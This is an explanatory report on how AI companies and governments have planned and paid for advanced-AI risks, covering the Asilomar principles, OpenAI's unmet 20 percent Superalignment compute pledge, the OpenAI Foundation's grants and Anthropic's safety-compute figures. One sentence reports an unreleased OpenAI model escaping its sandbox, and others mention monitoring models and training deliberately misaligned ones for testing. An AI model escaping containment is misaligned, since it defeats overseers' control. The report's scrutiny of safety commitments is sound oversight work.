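# How AI developers and governments have carried out commitments to plan and pay for advanced AI risks

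## What the principles ask for

Since 2017, AI researchers, AI companies and governments have made many public promises to prepare for the risks of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The risks range from cyberattacks and engineered viruses to people losing control of the systems. Some companies promised computing power for safety research. Others promised to test their models before release, or to stop work if a model proved too dangerous. Governments set up institutes and passed laws. Most of these promises rest on the idea that preparation should match the size of the risk. An early version of that idea appears in the Asilomar AI Principles, a widely signed list of 23 short statements from January 2017.

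### Drafting and endorsement

The principles came out of a conference at Asilomar, California. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre, described the meeting as a sequel to one in Puerto Rico in 2015. All three of the centre's co-founders gave talks or sat on panels at Asilomar.

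The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the meeting's organisers drafted the principles. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and condensed it into a draft. Before the meeting, they surveyed the attendees and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups debated the wording, added new principles and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90 percent of participants.

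That is a high level of agreement, though a list assembled this way tends towards wording that almost nobody minds. The participants also came by invitation, which Blue and Hogan (2024) object to in *Getting democracy wrong*. They argue that the format lets the people who build a technology set the terms of the debate and leaves the public and regulators to react.

The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. Research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI also endorsed the principles. The web page for the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) shows 5,720 signatories.

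The California State Legislature added its support for the principles in *ACR 215* (2018), which the Assembly passed in June and the Senate on 30 August. As a concurrent resolution, it records the legislature's opinion and creates no legal duty. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged at the time that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations." In 2023 the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for the legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), which an analysis for the California State Assembly called "virtually identical" to the original. ACR 96 went to a Senate committee that August, and its legislative history shows no later step. The full text, the legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), recites all 23 principles, expresses support for them, and contains one instruction, for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author.

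### What "commensurate" means

Two of the principles are about how much to prepare. Principle 20 is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and so "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources." Principle 21 is that risks, especially catastrophic ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact."

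In an interview for *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh complained that principle 20 would fit any technology that changes society. He listed the steam engine, the internet, social media and fire, and said that people had failed to plan well for several of them. He is right that the principle is general, but that is not much of a reason to reject it. The harder problem is deciding what "commensurate" means in practice.

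Economists and insurers normally read "expected impact" as expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If AI has a 1 percent chance of causing 100 trillion dollars of damage, the expected loss is 1 trillion dollars. A safety programme that cuts the chance by a tenth, to 0.9 percent, lowers the expected loss by 100 billion dollars, so it is worth paying up to that amount for the programme.

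If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the same one-tenth cut is worth 10 billion. The programme is also worth 10 billion if the chance is 1 percent but the programme only reduces it by a hundredth. If the chance is 10 percent but nobody knows of any research that would lower it, the right safety research budget is zero, although there would then be a strong case for not building the system. The right budget therefore depends on both the size of the risk and how far money would reduce it, and people know even less about how far money would reduce it than about its size.

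The economist Charles Jones worked through a fuller version of this calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides income between ordinary consumption and reducing a one-time risk of human extinction. At the best split, the following holds:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

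That is only a back-of-the-envelope figure, since η and δ both shift as spending rises. Jones therefore also solved the model numerically. The baseline case has a 1 percent risk about ten years away, half of which money could in principle remove, and a full year of national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. The figure moves a lot when one assumption changes:

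| Assumption in Jones's model | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year of GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year of GDP removes four fifths of the removable part | 12.5 |

In the last row, making the spending more effective lowers the best budget below the baseline, because the job takes less money. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. The input ranges are guesses. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. When Jones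 raised the top of the risk range to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

People who signed the same principles had different estimates of the risks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who signed, told Conn that "it is impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI. Dan Weld, who also signed, told the Future of Life Institute that talk of superhuman AI was probably a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses. Both could sincerely endorse "commensurate" efforts and still propose budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred.

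Jones's percentages are shares of national income and don't translate into a share of any firm's research budget. A company that causes a catastrophe bears only a small part of the damage, so one that weighs only its own expected loss will spend much less on safety than society would want. Jones raises as an open policy question whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### What the principles leave open

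Principles 20 and 21 don't identify who must do the planning or who would check it, and they set no amount or date. Principles 2 and 5 are only slightly more specific. Principle 2 calls for investment in AI to be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial use, but it also gives no amount. Principle 5 names "teams developing AI systems," who are supposed to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Blue and Hogan call many of the principles vague and inconsistent. They also cite critics who see voluntary principles in general as a way for industry to avoid regulation.

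In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Blue and Hogan recount that the letter quoted principle 20 and said this level of planning and management was not happening. The principle was vague enough that a laboratory could claim to be taking commensurate care already, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong.

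### The one-third proposal

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The first version appeared in October 2023 and the final one in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted the money spent on problems such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, understanding how models work inside, testing for dangerous abilities, and building defences against misuse. The IDAIS (2023) statement, from a meeting of scientists in Oxford in October 2023, asked leading developers for the same one-third minimum and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least that proportion.

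Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They argued that the safety problems need dedicated research because more computing power alone would not solve them, and that more work might well make progress because so few people had worked on many of them. They also thought that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation." In the expected-loss calculation, they were claiming that the risk is large and that the first extra dollars would lower it a good deal.

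These are decent reasons for spending much more than the field was spending, but they don't show that the share should be a third. The paper contains no calculation that leads to that fraction, only the remark that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities." The 1 to 3 percent is a share of publications, which may be quite different from the share of money. The third is probably best read as a rough marker of seriousness. It is at least concrete, in keeping with the view of Philip Torr, a co-author, who told the University of Oxford (2024) that it was time "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments."

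Some companies objected to proposals of this kind, citing high compliance costs and disproportionate liability, according to *Governments, Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Top Researchers Say*, a Reuters story published by VOA. Russell, another co-author, called the argument that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do. This exchange concerned the paper's legal proposals and did not address the fraction.

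A more damaging objection is that nobody agrees on what counts as safety research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* describes how Georgetown researchers counted safety papers in a database of 260 million articles. They had to judge which articles belonged, and chose a broad definition that went beyond existential risks. A company under pressure to reach a third could also choose a broad definition and relabel much of its ordinary work as safety research. Another weakness, which follows from the arithmetic above, is that spending set as a fixed share of the research budget rises and falls with that budget, whether or not the risk changes.

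A threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still useful. LawAI, a legal research group, makes this point about AI law by using the example of a speed limit, which could as well be 66 miles an hour as 65. A speed limit, however, uses a unit that drivers already agree on. In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still listed the right division of resources between capability research and safety techniques among the questions for a US government centre to answer in future guidelines.

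### Four kinds of promise

Most of the pledges that followed Asilomar are voluntary commitments, public promises that a company or government can break without legal penalty. They come in four kinds, and a few terms recur in all of them.

Some commitments promise **an amount** of money, staff or compute, such as OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models, and they usually count it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Checking such a promise means sorting a company's work into capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able, and safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended or to detect and limit harm from them. The two overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions better can serve both purposes. One remedy is a verified compute allocation disclosure,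 a regular report of how a company divides its compute among purposes, with an outside auditor checking the figures. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify today or in the near future. Fist and colleagues were more cautious a year later. They found no mature technology for checks between countries that distrust each other, and perhaps 50 people in the world working on it.

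A **procedure** is a promise to do certain things in a certain order, such as testing a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time) before releasing it. Companies usually write their procedures into a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a framework template for anyone to copy. It covers how to identify and analyse risks, how to decide whether they are acceptable, who runs the tests and with what resources, and who is responsible. A more demanding procedure is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues favour it because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in aviation and medical devices.

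Bengio and colleagues asked for conditional, or "if-then", commitments, which state the specific safety measures a company will take if it finds a specific dangerous capability in its systems. The strictest version is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if a model reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards. Such a promise requires little of a company until the condition is met, and by then a competitor may well be about to overtake it.

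In **joint action**, several companies or countries promise to act together so that none falls behind by being careful. The main example is pacing, or deliberately delaying the development of AI of a given capability. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to do this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, replied that "pacing" could mean many different policies and suggested tying it to measured risk thresholds.

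### Four tests

The same four questions apply to each of these promises.

- *Did anyone write it down?* A spoken assurance or a general aim is hard to hold anybody to. The exact words matter, in particular whether they include an amount, a date or a condition.
- *Did it get resources?* This covers money, compute and staff, and also the authority to delay a release.
- *Did the company or government follow it?* A promise can be fully funded and then dropped or rewritten when it becomes inconvenient. A conditional promise may go for years without any occasion to follow it.
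- *Did an outsider check?* Much depends on how much the outsider could see. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require on-site access for auditors from the start of a model's development, including access to its inner workings. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to that of an employee, comes near to this. An assessor who sees only the finished model and the company's own documents has to take the rest on trust.

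## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised a fifth of its compute for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Unlike the Asilomar principles, the promise specified an amount and a period. Ten months later OpenAI closed the team at the centre of the promise, and people who knew the team's work said it had never received close to that share. OpenAI maintained that the promise still stood and had never been for one team alone.

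### The announcement

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a 5 July post announcing its Superalignment team. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined, so the staff were only partly new.

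OpenAI was training its models partly on human feedback. The company argued that this method would eventually stop working because people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

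To reach this goal, the researchers would use AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems. They would automate the search for bad behaviour and for faults inside the models, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and admitted that it might fail. It also set a fairly demanding standard for success, which was evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

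OpenAI said in the post that, over the next four years, it would put a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" towards working out how to align superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute." But at the top of the post, OpenAI announced the team and the compute in one sentence and said the compute was for "this effort," which most readers would take to mean the team. Leike said at the time that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount," AIwire reported.

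### Refused requests and the end of the team

The main account of what followed is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a *Fortune* article that draws on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could request extra chips for new projects, called "flex" compute. According to these sources, the Superalignment team's regular allocation was far below 20 percent, and senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

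In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after this, while another said it had existed from the start. If the shortage did begin in July, the boardroom fight can't fully explain it. But the sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute.

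OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding their team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute," and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

Most of Kahn's evidence comes from anonymous sources, who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. People whose team has lost a fight over resources may well exaggerate how badly they were treated, but Leike said much the same under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, though Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, said that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model,"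 and emphasized rigorous testing of models under development. In the parts of their reply that Kahn reports, they did not discuss the 20 percent.

Two years later, a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman's trustworthiness by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more specific estimate. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) dates the investigation to April 2026. According to *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. The researchers also believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes the claim about hardware but, in the passages thezvi reproduces, does not dispute the percentage.

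### How much compute the promise meant

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so it did not have to increase the amount as it bought more chips. "Secured" could mean only the chips that OpenAI was already using, or it could include chips that it had reserved for later years.

The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

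An invented example shows how much depends on this. Let C be one year's worth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A fifth of C is 0.2C, which comes to 0.05C a year when spread evenly over four years. Now suppose that the company's yearly use starts at C and triples annually. It uses C, 3C, 9C and 27C, or 40C in all. The table gives the share of each year's compute that would go to alignment under different readings of the promise:

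| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2C in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.2C in total, mostly in the last year (0.01C for three years, then 0.17C) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.2C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

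Someone who remembers only "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" will probably think of the bottom row, 8C, which is 40 times the 0.2C in the top row. The tripling is an assumption, but any fast growth would also produce a large gap between the two rows.

The *New Yorker* estimate of one or two percent doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the most literal version of its promise. If the four people meant a share of the company's compute at the time, and that compute had roughly tripled by the end of the team's first year, then 1.7 percent of it would equal 5 percent of C, which is what an even spread of the smallest promise required. The estimate does rule out the version that most people thought they had heard, at least for the team's own share. Kahn's sources measured against the compute of July 2023 and said that the team never had anything close to 20 percent of that either.

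### From the announcement to the budget

The promise could have an effect only if someone added it to the quarterly compute budget, and OpenAI appears to have skipped most of the steps needed to do that.

Tracking the promise required a figure for the total compute from which the 20 percent would be taken. If the total had been 100 million chip-hours, for example, the team's share would have been 20 million, or 1.25 million a quarter if spread evenly over sixteen quarters. If OpenAI had written down a quarterly figure, the team could have compared it with each budget, and a manager who refused a request would have known whether the refusal put the company behind on its promise. OpenAI's post gave the percentage but not the total. Kahn's source said that the company never had clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent.

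Because the promise had no schedule, it was unclear whether a small allocation in the first year would be a breach or just a slow start. A manager could defer the compute every quarter and say each time that the rest would come later. Managers also faced plenty of pressure to defer, since the same chips could train the next model or serve paying customers.

Someone with authority over chips also needed to be responsible for keeping the promise. Sutskever and Leike were responsible for the research, but other executives decided who got the hardware. The team had an influential advocate while Sutskever was on the board, but that arrangement was fragile and ended with his position in the company. It would have been safer to reserve the compute in advance, so that other teams had to ask to use any of it.

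Finally, OpenAI did not commit to reporting publicly on its promise. Even an unaudited yearly statement of the chip-hours promised and used would have exposed the problem before the team collapsed. Verifying the figures would also have meant checking which projects OpenAI was counting as alignment.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its 20 percent promise, what steps it was taking to do so, and, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), but he did not give a figure for the compute used so far. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the senators more.

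### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's best argument is that it never promised the compute to a single team. Altman wrote on 1 August 2024, in a post included in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company." The original announcement of the promise partly supports him, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. If other groups were using large amounts of compute on alignment, outsiders could learn little from the Superalignment team's share about whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

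Altman's version covers more kinds of work than the original, though. In 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. "Safety efforts" could include both, so OpenAI could reach 20 percent by relabelling ordinary product work. The one-third proposal has the same weakness. Altman also left out "secured to date" and the four-year period, which makes the promised amount sound larger.

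OpenAI could also argue that it still had time in December 2026, since the four years from July 2023 end in July 2027. The research plan gives a decent reason to use the compute late, because the stage that needed vast amounts of it came after the team had built an automated researcher. In the example above, OpenAI could deliver the whole 0.2C in the fourth year with less than 1 percent of that year's compute. But then OpenAI could easily keep and document the smallest version of the promise, and it could have approved a struggling team's requests in the first year with little sacrifice.

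Some people thought that closing the team was reasonable in itself. OpenAI said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the idea seriously while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can find problems early and get their fixes adopted. A separate team may write papers that nobody uses, but it has its own budget, and outsiders can ask how large it is. Once the researchers are spread across the company, only OpenAI can add up how much compute they use, and it has to decide which projects count as safety work.

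*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, consider the focus on AI's threat to humanity overhyped. If they are right, 20 percent was probably too much. OpenAI can't easily make this argument, because it wrote in the 2023 post that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade.

### Safety staff and oversight after Superalignment

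Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work) and only about 16 remained by August. John Schulman, another co-founder, was among those who left. The count is an estimate by one former employee who had quit in protest, and it leaves out people working on the safety of existing products. Some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, which fits OpenAI's description of the reorganisation. In response to the article, a spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems."

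In late May 2024, OpenAI set up a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions for all its projects. Board members, including Altman, led the committee, which raised concerns that OpenAI was policing itself, Engadget reported. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, joined the board in August. Altman had left the committee by mid-September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). His departure made the committee more independent of management. OpenAI also changed it from an advisory group into an oversight committee of the board. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It had this power over releases, but it did not replace the research team that had been promised a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

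OpenAI moved resources towards safety again in August 2026. It paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. That month, the company's new safety monitoring of models as they run added about 20 percent to compute costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This is separate from the 20 percent of compute promised in 2023, which was for research into how to align much more capable models.

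### The OpenAI Foundation's 25 billion dollars

OpenAI made a larger promise in October 2025, this time in money. It restructured as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which committed 25 billion dollars to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience," meaning technical protections for a society that relies on AI, much as the cybersecurity industry protects the internet. This description comes from *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese finance site, so the details deserve some caution.

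The Foundation can afford the pledge on paper. At the end of 2025, it held 140.2 billion dollars in OpenAI shares and 26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The pledge is about 15 percent of that total. But the stake is not cash, and its value depends on the commercial success of the company whose risks some of the grants are supposed to reduce.

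The Foundation gave out about 41 million dollars in 2025. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved 1 billion dollars in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which draws on a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained. The amount approved is 4 percent of the 25 billion dollars pledged. At that pace, approving the full pledge would take nearly 17 years, though the Foundation is new and still hiring, so it will probably speed up.

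Little of the early money went to the risks of advanced AI. 理财随手记 reports that $40.5 million of the 2025 total went to 208 American nonprofits as unrestricted grants, mainly for community work and for widening access to AI's opportunities. The OpenAI Foundation repeated this programme in 2026. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 organisations that will share $50 million, including community services, arts groups and local newsrooms.

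The Foundation has put larger sums into health. It started a programme on Alzheimer's disease in April 2026, and in September *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than 125 million dollars in grants for scientific datasets. One recipient, OpenADMET, will build open data for predicting how the body absorbs and distributes a drug, so that fewer drugs fail in trials. This money is probably well spent, and it is within the terms of the pledge, but it does very little to keep people in control of advanced AI.

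The AI Resilience programme is the part of the pledge closest to Superalignment. The OpenAI Foundation describes it as support for "practical technical solutions" that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. IT之家 does not break down the 1 billion dollars by programme, so the total can't all be counted as safety spending. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its board, making him one of the people who decide how to split the money between medicine and AI risk.

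## How much compute Anthropic gives to safety, and who can check

When US senators asked OpenAI about its 20 percent promise, the company did not say how much compute it had used. Anthropic has reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety research. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counts as safety research and how much compute it has in total, and no outsider had verified it when Anthropic published it.

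### One week in July

Anthropic released the figure on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The release covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

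According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic measured its compute use from 13 to 20 July and found that safety research took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, or about 12 percent counting only the research and development that AI itself carries out. The report doesn't explain the difference, but large training runs probably account for much of it, since they use many chips and little of that work is safety research.

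Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out both the compute for its safety classifiers, which screen what users ask and what models answer, and any safety research that also made models more capable. A company that wanted to look generous would have counted both, which is some reason to believe that the 6 percent isn't inflated.

### What the 6 percent leaves out

Anthropic's 6 percent figure is safety's share of the compute used for research and development, which excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions. If research and development took half of all Anthropic's compute, for example, safety would get 3 percent of the total.

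| Research and development, share of all compute | Safety research, share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 62% | 3.7% |
| 73% | 4.4% |

The last two rows use figures from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026). Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates from a 2026 Anthropic filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending, leaving at least 62 to 73 percent for everything else. The share for research and development is uncertain because some of the remainder may be internal use that isn't research, and spending is not quite the same as chip-hours. Gan bases the safety share on the July week.

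A figure from a single week can also mislead. Suppose that safety research uses 6 units of compute a week and all other research and development uses 94, of which 40 are for one large training run. Safety's share is 6 percent. When the run ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers instead, the share rises to 10 percent, although safety researchers have the same number of chips as before. A company that chooses which week to report can therefore show a higher share by picking one between large runs. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute spending was also doubling about every six months up to mid-2026, so the July figure may have gone out of date quickly.

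Anthropic's 6 percent compute share isn't directly comparable to the older proposals because they are shares of different things. OpenAI's 20 percent was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and the one-third proposal covers whole research and development budgets, including salaries. According to IT之家, Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so the compute share doesn't measure the company's overall effort.

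A hypothetical budget shows how large that effect could be. In this example, a company spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute ($480 million) and a quarter of the staff ($500 million), it gets 9.8 percent of the whole budget. That is far below a third, even with a quarter of the researchers working on safety, because most of the money goes to compute.

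### Deciding what counts as safety

The figure also depends on how a company counts research that serves both safety and capability. Suppose a company uses 6 percent of its research compute for work that helps only safety, and another 20 percent for work that helps both. It can report 6 percent or 26 percent without lying, and a required minimum would push it towards reporting the higher figure.

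Westover and Sheffield (2026) give a stricter definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, so they need a rule for what falls under the limit. They start with the simplest rule, which treats everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, and then exempt certain kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development." The exemptions let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and give outsiders access to the models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

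Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a limit on compute for capabilities activities. Cutting that compute should slow AI progress substantially. It should still do so if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the limit. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities. In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than exempt real capability research. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would drop the ones for safety and product work.

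They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes sense when the goal is to slow progress, since other activities use most of the compute, but it is a poor way to measure how seriously a company takes safety. Fifty people working on alignment theory would hardly appear in the accounts.

A strict definition also has a drawback. A method that makes models both safer and more capable would use up a company's capability allowance, so the company might choose a less useful safety project that is exempt. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier discuss a related problem with laws that apply only above a certain amount of compute or development cost. They argue that ambiguities in the counting create loopholes, and they want accounting standards that leave less room for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing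 risks. Those two aims conflict when work improves both safety and capabilities. A company that publishes its safety spending could report such work on a separate line, so that readers could see both the 6 percent and the 26 percent in the example above.

### What outsiders have seen at Anthropic

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It says the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of compute given to safety.

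METR's work at Anthropic that autumn gives some idea of how an outside check could work, although the nonprofit was studying how far AI had sped up the company's research, not how the company divided its compute. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

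That is much more access than outsiders usually get. But readers of METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), can't retrace most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material.

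The share of compute that goes to safety should be easier to publish than research results, because a percentage reveals fewer secrets. Anthropic has already published one, but showing that the percentage is right is harder than publishing it.

### Verified compute allocation disclosure

In November 2026, three researchers writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a way to verify how AI companies allocate their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the general case for regular, independently audited compute reports. Such a system would let a company prove to others how much of its compute it uses for AI research, which it can't do today. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure.

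The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and datasets, with links to any other jobs and AI agents the job started. For customers' use, it records the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text is later used in training. It also keeps the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

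Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. If safety researchers use old chips for 1,000 hours, and capability researchers use chips three times as fast for 1,000 hours, safety research accounts for half the hours but a quarter of the compute. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.

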